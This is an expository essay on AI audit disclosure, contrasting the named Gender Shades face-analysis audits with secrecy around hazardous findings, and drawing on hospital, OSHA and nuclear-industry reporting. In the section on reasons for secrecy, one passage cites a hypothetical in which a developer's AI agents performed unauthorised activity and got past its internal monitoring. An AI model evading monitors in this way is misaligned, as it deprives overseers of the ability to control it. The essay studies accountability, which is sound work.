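# Naming Audited AI Companies and Keeping Hazardous Audit Findings Secret

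## Why audits name companies and why some findings are kept secret

An AI audit is an independent check on an AI product or the company that makes it. Auditors publish some of their results in full. In 2018 *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial face-analysis software, listed error rates beside the names of the companies selling the products, so buyers and regulators could read them. Auditors publish far less from tests for dangerous knowledge. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, has tested whether models from the AI company Anthropic would share sensitive nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic said it brought in the agency because the subject is so sensitive that a private company would find it hard to do such testing alone. An auditor cannot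 safely publish a question that draws out usable weapons advice, or the answer to it, so the public may learn that such a test took place without seeing its findings.

Gender Shades put pressure on companies through publicity. When publicizing a finding could hurt people, the pressure has to come from something else, and outsiders have a harder time telling whether a company withheld the finding because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

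### Audits and accountability

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, aimed at accountability. Independent means that the assessors work separately from the team that built the system, though the same company may employ them. The target must be concrete, such as a product, model or dataset. The definition does not require auditors to name the target publicly, but the published results of a *named audit* identify the company and product tested.

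What an auditor can see and publish depends largely on whether it has a contract with the company. Auditors without one choose their own targets, but Birhane and colleagues note that they struggle to get the information they need and risk retaliation once the results are published. A contract gives the auditor access but also imposes terms. Contracts matter most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because the developer (the company that builds the model) holds so much of the relevant evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who give auditors access usually do so under custom contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

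Accountability is a vague term, but *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it clearly. A person or organisation is accountable when they have an obligation to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and they may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and under Bovens's definition they only have to be possible.

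Bovens concludes that transparency alone is not accountability, since a company can post figures that no forum ever examines. Bovens also concludes that the examining body need not impose penalties itself. An ombudsman, for example, exposes mismanagement, and parliament then presses the minister. Most AI audits divide the work similarly, with the auditor measuring and somebody else having to act.

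Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, together with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only a subset led to the accountability they aimed at. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) reads the same survey more hopefully for audits outside universities, finding that significant sanctions often follow. Its example is the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which fined TikTok over its use of children's data. The two readings are compatible if the outcome depends on who conducts the audit, since regulators can impose sanctions themselves but academics rely on others to act on their findings.

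When the public cannot read the evidence, it has to rely on auditors to read it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) calls this indirect accountability and says that auditing must improve a company's real control over its processes as well as its reputation. If a company can gain the reputation without the control, there is no accountability, an outcome critics call audit-washing. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for DNA-analysis software, cites research on New York City's Local Law 144, which covers AI hiring systems. An audit can apparently satisfy that law without fully assessing bias.

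### How a published name leads to consequences

Customers can use audited error rates to choose between companies only if the companies are named. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to work partly through such choices, because businesses and government agencies could rely on a shared assessment instead of each testing a model themselves. Competitors could then advertise better results. Without a public comparison, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety work.

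Journalists can turn a result into a scandal, and Bovens counts the resulting damage as a real consequence. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism, lost her public image and her career to bad publicity, apart from the proceedings against her in a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice. Investors also respond to bad news. Brundage and colleagues worry that an auditor might be sued after honest results set off a backlash or a fall in the company's share price, so naming a company may be risky for the auditor too. Of these groups, only legislators and courts can order people to testify and make a change compulsory.

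These audiences need different information. A customer can act on the company's name and the audit's verdict. A competitor who wants to claim a better product needs figures measured the same way for both products, and a court may want the underlying evidence.

Market pressure is also weak on a company with few customers to lose, however much an auditor publishes. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., one of the developers that do not prioritise selling to businesses, or even releasing a product.

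### When true information does harm

The case against publishing starts from the concept of an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of the forms matter for audits. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which is enough for a capable person to work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a potent idea that was already public, so an attacker no longer has to search for it.

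Most bias findings carry little hazard of any of these kinds. If an audit shows that a face-analysis product misjudges one group of people more often than another, readers can stop buying the product, sue over it or fix it, but few could use the error rates to hurt anybody. There are exceptions, such as a person trying to evade a face-matching camera who might want to know whose faces it misses, but they rarely outweigh the interests of the people the system misjudges.

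Suppose an evaluator, meaning an outside tester, gets a language model to supply a missing step in making a biological weapon. The transcript is a data hazard, and a one-paragraph description of the approach may be an idea hazard. Even if the evaluator announces only that this model gives good help with this kind of weapon, an attacker learns which product to use and what to ask about. Naming the company, which was harmless in the bias audit, therefore adds to the danger. A *hazardous finding* is one whose details could help someone cause serious harm. Not every misuse test produces one, because a model that refuses or repeats textbook material gives an attacker little to work with. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models because of such risks.

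Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to a hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because the information is worth more than the risk. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention to the information. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable, and the British government's attempt to ban Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher* turned a dull book into a bestseller.

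### Three reasons for secrecy

A company might give three reasons for withholding a finding: it would endanger the public, reveal trade secrets, or embarrass the company or expose it to legal action. The first is the most respectable. Bostrom's typology classifies these as enemy hazard, intellectual property hazard and embarrassment hazard, and in practice they differ in who gets hurt. Publishing a weapons recipe could hurt strangers, while a leaked training method weakens the company against its rivals and an embarrassing fact damages its reputation, perhaps deservedly.

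One finding can involve all of them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, imagine evaluators who discover that a developer's internal monitoring missed unauthorised activity by its AI agents, although the developer had assured the public that it worked. A description of how the agents got past the monitor could help an attacker until someone fixes the flaw, and the monitor's design may be a trade secret. Neither reason applies to the fact that the public assurance was wrong, but a company that blacks out the whole passage "for security" hides that fact too. Charnock and colleagues accept redaction of sensitive material but not of findings that are merely unfavourable.

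Even here, the company has some reasonable grounds for wanting secrecy. Evidence that an auditor collects can end up in court, as when a US federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach. Charnock and colleagues point out that as long as assessments are voluntary, developers that agree to them take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid by refusing, so some may stop agreeing. Exposure can also make people less frank. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, where publishing detailed transcripts seems to have discouraged dissent and lowered the quality of debate. These are much stronger arguments for care over timing and wording than for permanent silence, and Bostrom also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

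### Publishing a finding in parts

An auditor can publish some parts of a finding and keep others secret. These parts include the fact that an audit took place, the company's name, the verdict, the size of the effect, the evidence and the method. For example, in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model's chemical and biological risk does not exceed that of another of its models, Mythos 5. That statement gives a name and a verdict without revealing any test questions.

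The reader also has to trust the figure, which is hard to check without the method behind it. This is a problem even where no weapon is involved. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card, some of which depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods. But publishing the method also has risks. In biology, the test questions and answer keys may themselves be hazardous, as Brundage and colleagues observe, and a developer that has seen a test can train its model to pass it.

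Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure. At every level they assume that the developer's own staff receive the full findings.

| Level | What the public learns | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing | Everything, including the fact that a review took place |
| A statement that the review occurred | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | The verdict, the size of the effect, the evidence and the method |
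| A summary report | The above, plus the scope, main findings, access given, limitations and recommendations | The detailed evidence |
| A detailed report | The above, plus the methods, specific findings, supporting evidence and open questions | Redacted passages |

Developers are likely to agree most readily to the levels at the top of the table, which are also the least useful to outsiders. A bare statement may even mislead readers who take the developer's participation as a sign that its practices are sound. A detailed report lets readers separate well-supported conclusions from tentative ones, but it leads to longer arguments over redaction and a greater risk of exposing something an attacker could use. The agreement might also contain an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings as long as it lets the public know that the engagement happened, in which case the public gets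 only a statement instead of the planned report.

The table is a ladder, and real arrangements need not follow it. An auditor could publish measurements and methods in full and leave out only the name, which would inform researchers and give customers nothing to act on. Four questions make such different arrangements comparable:

- Which company and product did the auditor name, if any? Without a name, customers and investors cannot direct pressure at anyone in particular.
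- Who saw the evidence? Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a summary for the public. A finding can therefore be secret from the public and still reach someone able to judge it.
- Who could compel a change? An evaluator who can only recommend is in a different position from a regulator who can fine the company or a court that can give it an order.
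- Could an outsider detect suppression? A *redaction statement*, in which the evaluator says publicly whether material was removed and whether the conclusions depend on it, at least shows where the gap is. If the company has a right of *silent exit*, it can leave an assessment without the public learning that it ever took part, and there is no gap to notice.

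## Gender Shades: what happened when face-analysis vendors were named

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++, all offered a service that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. An app developer sends the picture to the vendor through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and gets back the label "male" or "female". None of the three vendors documented how often that label was right on any standard test. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured this from outside, with the access any customer had. Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Timnit Gebru's affiliation on the paper is Microsoft Research, so one of the two auditors worked for a company being tested.

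### The benchmark and the error rates

Researchers usually test such software on a benchmark, a fixed set of photographs with known answers. Benchmarks then contained few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, which a US government agency had released as a geographically diverse set, Buolamwini and Gebru counted 4.4% darker-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. A product could misclassify every darker-skinned woman in IJB-A and still score above 95%.

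They therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of six national parliaments. Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa supplied most of the darker-skinned faces, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden most of the lighter-skinned ones. All six countries rank high for the share of women in parliament. Parliamentarians are also public figures whose photographs governments post online under permissive licences. The portraits are easy to classify because the sitters cooperate and the poses vary little, so the researchers expected higher error rates on less controlled pictures.

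Three annotators, including the two authors, labelled the faces, and a dermatologist gave the definitive skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Gender Shades used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. It grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker", so that a one-step labelling error would usually not change a face's group. It based gender labels on names, titles and appearance, and used only "male" and "female" because the products return no other labels. The paper acknowledges that these two labels cannot represent transgender people.

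In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the three products and counted how often each one gave the wrong label.

| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

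IBM's product misclassified about 94 of roughly 270 darker-skinned women as men, and about one of 385 lighter-skinned men as a woman. The overall figures, which a vendor would naturally advertise, hide this gap almost completely. So do the figures for women alone or for darker skin alone, because the errors are concentrated among darker-skinned women. Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told a US House committee that when the audit split women by individual skin type, the error rate reached 47% in one group, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

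Differences in photo quality are unlikely to explain most of the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked the results for the South African portraits alone, which were of good quality and included both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned members. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women. This does not prove that skin tone itself confuses the software. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have lacked certain face shapes, or certain ways of presenting as a woman, that tend to go with darker skin.

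### Private notice, then publication

On December 19, 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii with the company names removed and told them when it would become public. The companies had about seven weeks before the *New York Times* reported the results on February 9, 2018. The published paper named all three vendors. Buolamwini and Gebru also released a website, a video and simple charts for people who don't read technical papers, and presented the work at an academic conference on February 24.

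Security researchers handle software flaws in much the same way, often setting a deadline after which they publish whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. Buolamwini and Gebru had no contract with the vendors, so no vendor could veto publication or edit the results. They also had no power to order the vendors to change their products.

IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, on the eve of the conference, where Buolamwini presented IBM's own updated results alongside the audit. IBM reported that the new version misclassified 3.46% of darker-skinned women on its replica of the benchmark. In May it published principles on trust and transparency. Microsoft updated its product after 189 days and meanwhile set up an internal committee on AI ethics. Both companies cited Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and both said broader training data was part of the fix.

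Megvii updated Face++ a day after Microsoft's update and seems to have engaged the least. This impression is based on a search of English-language company posts and American media, which would have missed anything Megvii said in Chinese.

### The follow-up audit

On August 21, 2018, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of Toronto, ran the parliamentary portraits through the three updated products. They also added Amazon's Rekognition and a product from Kairos, a small face-recognition company. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies.

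| Product | Named in first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | No measurement | 22.50% | 6.60% |
| Amazon | No | No measurement | 31.37% | 8.66% |

The updates also lowered overall error, by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points, so the vendors did not have to give up accuracy on one group to improve it on another. All five products did worst on darker-skinned women and best on lighter-skinned men, on whom Amazon and Kairos made no errors. The three named companies' products had shown the same pattern in 2017, except that Face++ had done best on darker-skinned men.

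IBM's 3.46% error rate and the auditors' 17% describe the same group of people and, as far as outsiders can tell, much the same software. They can both be correct because IBM counted only the labels in which its software was more than 99% confident, while the auditors accepted whichever label scored higher. Gender Shades had already found that IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned faces but ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. A 99% rule would therefore probably exclude many of the darker-skinned women who were hard for the software to classify, which would lower the reported error rate. The auditors' method also excluded some portraits, those in which a product failed to find a face.

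### How much of the improvement came from naming

The three named companies improved and the two unnamed ones lagged far behind, as one would expect if publicity works. But the comparison covers only five companies and has several weaknesses.

Nobody tested Amazon's or Kairos's product on these portraits in 2017, so we don't know where either company started. Each might have improved as fast as the companies audited that year, but from a worse start, or might not have improved at all. Amazon's 2018 score for darker-skinned women looks much like IBM's and Face++'s scores before the audit, which suggests that a large vendor could stay at that level if no one drew attention to it.

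The auditors also picked the original three companies for their market share and public demonstrations, and Face++ partly to see whether a product from Asia would behave differently. They added Amazon because it was promoting Rekognition to police, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with Gender Shades. Kairos's founder had written an article about the problem, so the company had felt some of the pressure without being named. Its 22.50% error could mean that general publicity has little effect on a company that isn't named, but it could equally mean that Kairos, as a small company, had less data and fewer engineers to work on the problem. Amazon wasn't a clean comparison either, because the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had named it in a separate test in July 2018, in which Rekognition falsely matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots.

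The timing of the updates and the vendors' own announcements are better evidence. Three companies updated the same feature within about six months of the notice, and two of them cited the audit, so it very likely had some influence. The dates don't show whether the vendors responded to being told of the results or to being named publicly, because they learned of the results and the coming publication together. IBM must have started work before the first press coverage. It might have acted on a private letter alone, or it might have acted only because publicity was coming. Randomised comparisons of public and private reports in other fields, including hospital care, are a better guide to that question than the responses of five software vendors.

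The biggest gains came on darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out, but this is partly because the vendors had at most 0.8% error to remove on lighter-skinned men. The gains might also be specific to official portraits, the kind of picture used in the benchmark. The benchmark had not been released to the public or to any company before the second test, but Gender Shades described it fully enough for IBM to build a copy, and a vendor could have tuned its software to such portraits. Raji and Buolamwini raised this possibility themselves and called for tests on a separate balanced set of faces.

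The follow-up supports the modest claim that companies that already had the means to fix a fault did so quickly once they knew the public would see it. No one can say how much of the improvement of 17.7 to 30.4 points would have happened anyway.

### Amazon's objections

The follow-up came out in January 2019 and this time named Amazon. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), responded in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the research was misleading.

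Wood's main complaint was that the auditors had tested the wrong feature. Facial analysis guesses attributes such as gender or whether someone is smiling. Facial recognition, which police use to look for suspects, matches a face against other faces. A high error rate in analysis is little direct evidence of a high error rate in recognition. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), from a technology-policy think tank, made the same criticism of the news coverage. Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use a gender label to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Her reply justifies testing the gender feature, but Wood was right about the distinction, and a reader who took 31.37% for the rate at which Rekognition falsely matched women to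 suspects had misunderstood the study.

The second dispute concerned confidence scores. AWS said that the paper did not state the confidence level used, and that police should rely only on matches scoring at least 99%. At least one customer ignored the advice. A spokesperson for the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told the website Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold", though the office later added that it used Rekognition only for leads. Buolamwini also pointed out that software can give a wrong answer a high confidence score.

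Amazon's strongest factual point was that the auditors had tested an old version of Rekognition. They ran their test in August, Amazon updated the software in November, and the paper appeared in January without a retest. Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new version. That is a fair question about harm, but the audit's figure was still for the old version.

AWS also described two tests of its own. It found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender labels on 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. It also found no false matches when it compared parliamentary photographs with a million other faces at the 99% threshold. These results may well be sound, but outsiders could not verify them. AWS sorted people by ethnicity instead of skin type and, as Buolamwini objected, said too little about its images for anyone to assess them.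 A strict threshold can also eliminate false matches while rejecting true ones, and AWS did not report how many true matches it missed.

AWS complained that the researchers had not taken up its direct offers to collaborate, while Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) reported that Buolamwini had emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, the summer before. In April 2019, other experts rejected Amazon's rebuttal in an open letter and asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to police. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* lists 26 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Because Buolamwini and Raji had published their figures and reasoning,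 people with no stake in the original study could judge the dispute on its merits.

### From error rates to limits on police use

By then the debate had moved beyond gender labels. Civil-rights groups and Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in letters to companies, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to three federal agencies. In May 2019, San Francisco banned its city departments from using facial recognition. A week later, Buolamwini asked Congress for a moratorium on police adoption of the technology. She said American police departments were not required to publish how well their systems performed.

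The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal measurement agency, was already testing face-recognition software submitted by companies and publishing results that identified the developer. In December 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms, covering most of the industry. In one-to-one matching, where software decides whether two photographs show the same person, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. NIST often found the highest rates among African American women. These results supplied the evidence on recognition that Wood had said the gender audit lacked, but they could not settle the argument over Rekognition. AWS had explained that Rekognition runs across a large cloud system and cannot be downloaded for testing elsewhere. A government test that depends on submissions can therefore miss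 a product that two researchers can test with a customer account.

In June 2020, during the protests against racism and police violence in the United States, all three large American vendors restricted their products. IBM left the facial-recognition market and shut down the API whose error had dropped by 17.7 points. Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. The audits gave campaigners figures to cite, but the timing suggests that the protests were the immediate cause. The restrictions were voluntary, so the companies could define and withdraw them as they liked.

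In May 2021, Amazon extended its pause until further notice. Congress has still not passed a moratorium, though five members reintroduced a bill for one on September 25, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). The bill would bar federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and press states to follow by attaching conditions to federal grants. Agencies could use such systems only with explicit authorisation from Congress (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Mills also reports that the ACLU filed two lawsuits in 2026, in Maryland and Florida, over wrongful arrests that followed incorrect matches.

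Amazon's pledge covered police but not other state customers. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported from leaked documents that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for facial recognition of Palestinians, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. AWS responded that it could not see what its customers run, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. The documents do not show what confidence threshold the military used or that a match led to any particular arrest.

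### Criticism from the auditors

Some of the sharpest criticism of this kind of audit came from people who had carried out such audits. *Saving Face* (2020), by Raji, Buolamwini, Gebru and colleagues, sets out five ethical concerns about auditing face software and warns that a well-meant audit can harm the people it is supposed to protect.

One danger is that vendors fix only what the auditor measured. Gender Shades examined one task, two skin groups, two genders and three companies. Such a narrow target concentrates pressure, but it also lets vendors see exactly how little they have to do. Microsoft could reduce its error on darker-skinned women to 1.5% without improving how well its software handled age, matched faces, or worked for people whom the labels "male" and "female" do not fit.

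Fixing a system's bias can also harm the people in the photographs. A vendor that wants to do better on darker skin needs more pictures of darker-skinned people, and it may collect them without asking. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset to address the faults that the audit had found, and filled it with photographs from Flickr. The people who uploaded them had chosen permissive licences, but they could hardly have agreed to the photographs being used to train face recognition. Private citizens in holiday snaps are in a different position from the parliamentarians whose pictures the audit took from government websites. Buolamwini told Congress that even labelling a face can take away people's ability to say for themselves what their race or gender is.

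Accuracy may also be the wrong goal. A product that recognises darker-skinned women reliably is a better tool for watching them, and Buolamwini argued that face software can be abused however accurate it is. She cited a report that IBM had given New York police a way to search video by skin tone. An audit that reports only error rates can leave readers thinking the product is acceptable once the rates fall. Raji and Buolamwini accept part of this criticism, and distinguish equal error rates from justice in how people build and use the technology. Measuring error rates is still useful, but lower rates don't show that the technology is built or used justly.

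### Why publication could work here

Buolamwini and Gebru needed no special permission for their audit because the vendors sold API access to anyone. The APIs let them test the models directly, rather than through an app. They never saw the training data or the code and did not need to. This approach still carried legal risk, since auditors who use a product in unadvertised ways can breach its terms of service or even American computer-crime law. But no vendor could make the test conditional on a confidentiality agreement.

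The finding was also simple enough to state in one sentence. A journalist, senator or shareholder could understand that a product misclassified a third of darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men, without knowing how the software worked. But that simplicity also contributed to the confusion between face analysis and face recognition.

Sceptics could rebuild the test because "Gender Shades" listed the parliaments, explained the labels, and used portraits from public websites. IBM rebuilt it and got a much lower error rate. The difference came from a confidence setting that outsiders could identify and debate. Amazon said it could not reproduce the follow-up study, and its objections were specific enough for other researchers to answer in public.

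Naming the vendors put pressure on them because they were named alongside rivals. Raji and Buolamwini argue that a study that hides vendors' identities puts no pressure on any company, and that a study of a single vendor creates no competitive pressure. With three companies in one table, each could see that buyers had alternatives and that it would look worse if a competitor updated its product. Microsoft and Megvii released their updates within a day of each other, though that may be a coincidence.

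The auditors had very little reason to withhold anything, since the error rates would hardly help anyone do harm. The main risk in releasing the portraits was that vendors would train on them and spoil the next test, so the auditors kept the compiled set private until they had run the test again. The same paper could include the method, the error rates, the company names and everything else readers needed to judge the result.

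## Confidential reports on hospitals, nuclear plants and banks

Gender Shades does not show whether a private report alone would have made the vendors act. Hospitals, nuclear power plants and banks offer better evidence, because outsiders have assessed them privately for decades. Some private reports changed very little, and the ones that worked usually came with some other pressure to act.

### Public and private report cards in Wisconsin

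In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative through which employers around Madison, Wisconsin, buy health care, published QualityCounts, a report on 24 local hospitals. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, compared these hospitals with the state's other 98 general hospitals. The researchers chose at random which of the 98 would privately get their own scores and which would get nothing. The 24 hospitals also got a detailed private copy of their own results. They therefore knew about as much about themselves as the privately informed hospitals did, but the public could read their scores too.

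The Alliance scored each hospital on surgery, non-surgical care, hip and knee operations, cardiac care and maternity care. It used state records of deaths and complications, adjusted for how ill the patients were, to rate each hospital better than expected, as expected or worse than expected. Eight of the 24 hospitals had poor scores in maternity care and three in cardiac care. The Alliance listed the best performers at the top and marked them with a band of colour. The report went out with the Madison newspaper, and employers sent it to their workers' homes.

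Seven hospitals dropped out for lack of usable data, six of them from the private-report group, leaving 115. About nine months after publication, the researchers asked chief executives, medical directors and quality directors what their hospitals were doing to improve. Two years after publication, they checked patient outcomes, which they reported in Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), *Hospital Performance Reports*.

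| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 24 | 41 | 46 |
| Average number of maternity improvement activities, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average number of cardiac improvement activities, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Poor maternity scorers working to reduce bleeding after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Poor maternity scorers still worse than expected after two years | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

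(The group sizes in the top row come from the study's table of hospital characteristics and add up to 111, four fewer than the total in its text.)

Hospitals saw bleeding as a major cause of their low maternity scores. Seven of the eight publicly rated hospitals were working on the problem, compared with about a quarter of those that received private reports, even though poor scorers in both groups had the same information about themselves.

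But hospitals were randomly assigned only between a private report and no report. The public group consisted of the hospitals in the Alliance's area. They resembled the others in size and past performance, but the Alliance had already been pressing them on quality, which may have made them readier to act. People there were also more willing to answer the survey, with 75% of those approached responding, against 52% at hospitals that got no report. The later outcome data remove the worry that hospitals exaggerated their efforts, but not the possibility that the public group differed from the others to begin with.

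The randomised evidence on private reports is mixed. Among hospitals with poor maternity scores, those that got a private report were no more likely to have left the bottom category two years later than those that got no report. But when Hibbard and colleagues analysed the changes in all the hospitals' scores and adjusted for hospital size, the private-report group improved significantly more than the no-report group, and about as much as the public-report group. The private and public groups tied because of one large hospital, the only one in the public report whose rating fell. Without it, the average improvement was 0.69 for the public group, 0.37 for the private group and 0.10 for the no-report group. Excluding one hospital after seeing the data makes this comparison weak evidence, and eight poor performers is a small sample. Private reports probably helped somewhat, and public ones probably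 helped more, especially at the hospitals with the most to fix.

The public report did not work by sending patients elsewhere. The researchers found no shift away from low-rated hospitals in 2,234 hospital stays from the years before and after publication. Most local doctors practised at only one hospital, so changing hospitals usually meant changing doctors. The report did affect hospitals' reputations. Before publication, 40% of the people surveyed could correctly name a lower-rated hospital. Among those who had come across the report, 63% could do so just afterwards and 46% could two years later. Managers of low-scoring hospitals had told the researchers that they expected damage to their public image but not to their market share.

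Publicity also had drawbacks. On a five-point scale, staff at the publicly rated hospitals rated the validity of the data 2.1, compared with 2.6 at the privately rated ones, and staff at the lowest-scoring hospitals were the most dismissive. The publicly rated hospitals put their extra effort into the areas that the Alliance had scored. On general priorities such as pain control and preventing falls, the three groups looked similar. Private reports avoid most of the resentment, but many managers of poorly scoring hospitals in Wisconsin seem to have read them and done little.

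### Press releases about workplace safety

A public report can also change the behaviour of organisations it doesn't mention. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, has reason to want this because it and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA did not announce these cut-offs publicly.

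Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cut-off to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine. An employer fined $41,000 has probably committed similar violations to one fined $39,000, but OSHA sends the local newspaper and the trade press a press release naming only the first. If nearby workplaces then behave differently in the two cases, the press release is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

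An OSHA press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Serious injuries fell too. The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much compliance as one press release. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), *Regulation by Shaming*, estimated 40 or more inspections but reported the same 73%, so the inspection estimate is much less certain than the main result.

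The effect appeared only where labour unions were strong. Johnson suggests that workers with bargaining power can use a press release to demand safer conditions, while those without it can do little with the information. Business partners may also react. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the firm's violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. A former head of OSHA recalled company lawyers saying that their clients feared a press release more than a fine. OSHA still names employers, and its *News Releases* (2026) for February include one on Horizon Biofuels, which the agency cited after a deadly explosion.

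An employer just below the cut-off still got an inspection and a fine, but its neighbours were less likely to hear about them. A confidential audit has the same weakness, because the audited company can fix its problems without anybody else being warned about them. American nuclear operators partly solved this by sharing the results with one another.

### How the nuclear industry grades its own plants

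In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, US nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) gives the institute's budget for that year as $81.6 million, mostly from members' dues, and its staff as about 360. In 2006 the industry also lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments, many of them on inspection teams.

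INPO and its members write performance objectives that often go beyond what the law requires. A team visits each plant, compares what it sees with the objectives, and presents its findings to senior managers. INPO then sends the company a written report and an overall numerical grade. In the 1980s, the lowest grade was 5. The company must fix the problems, and INPO checks that it does. Neither may share the report with outsiders. Members also agree to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits and not to use its information for commercial advantage.

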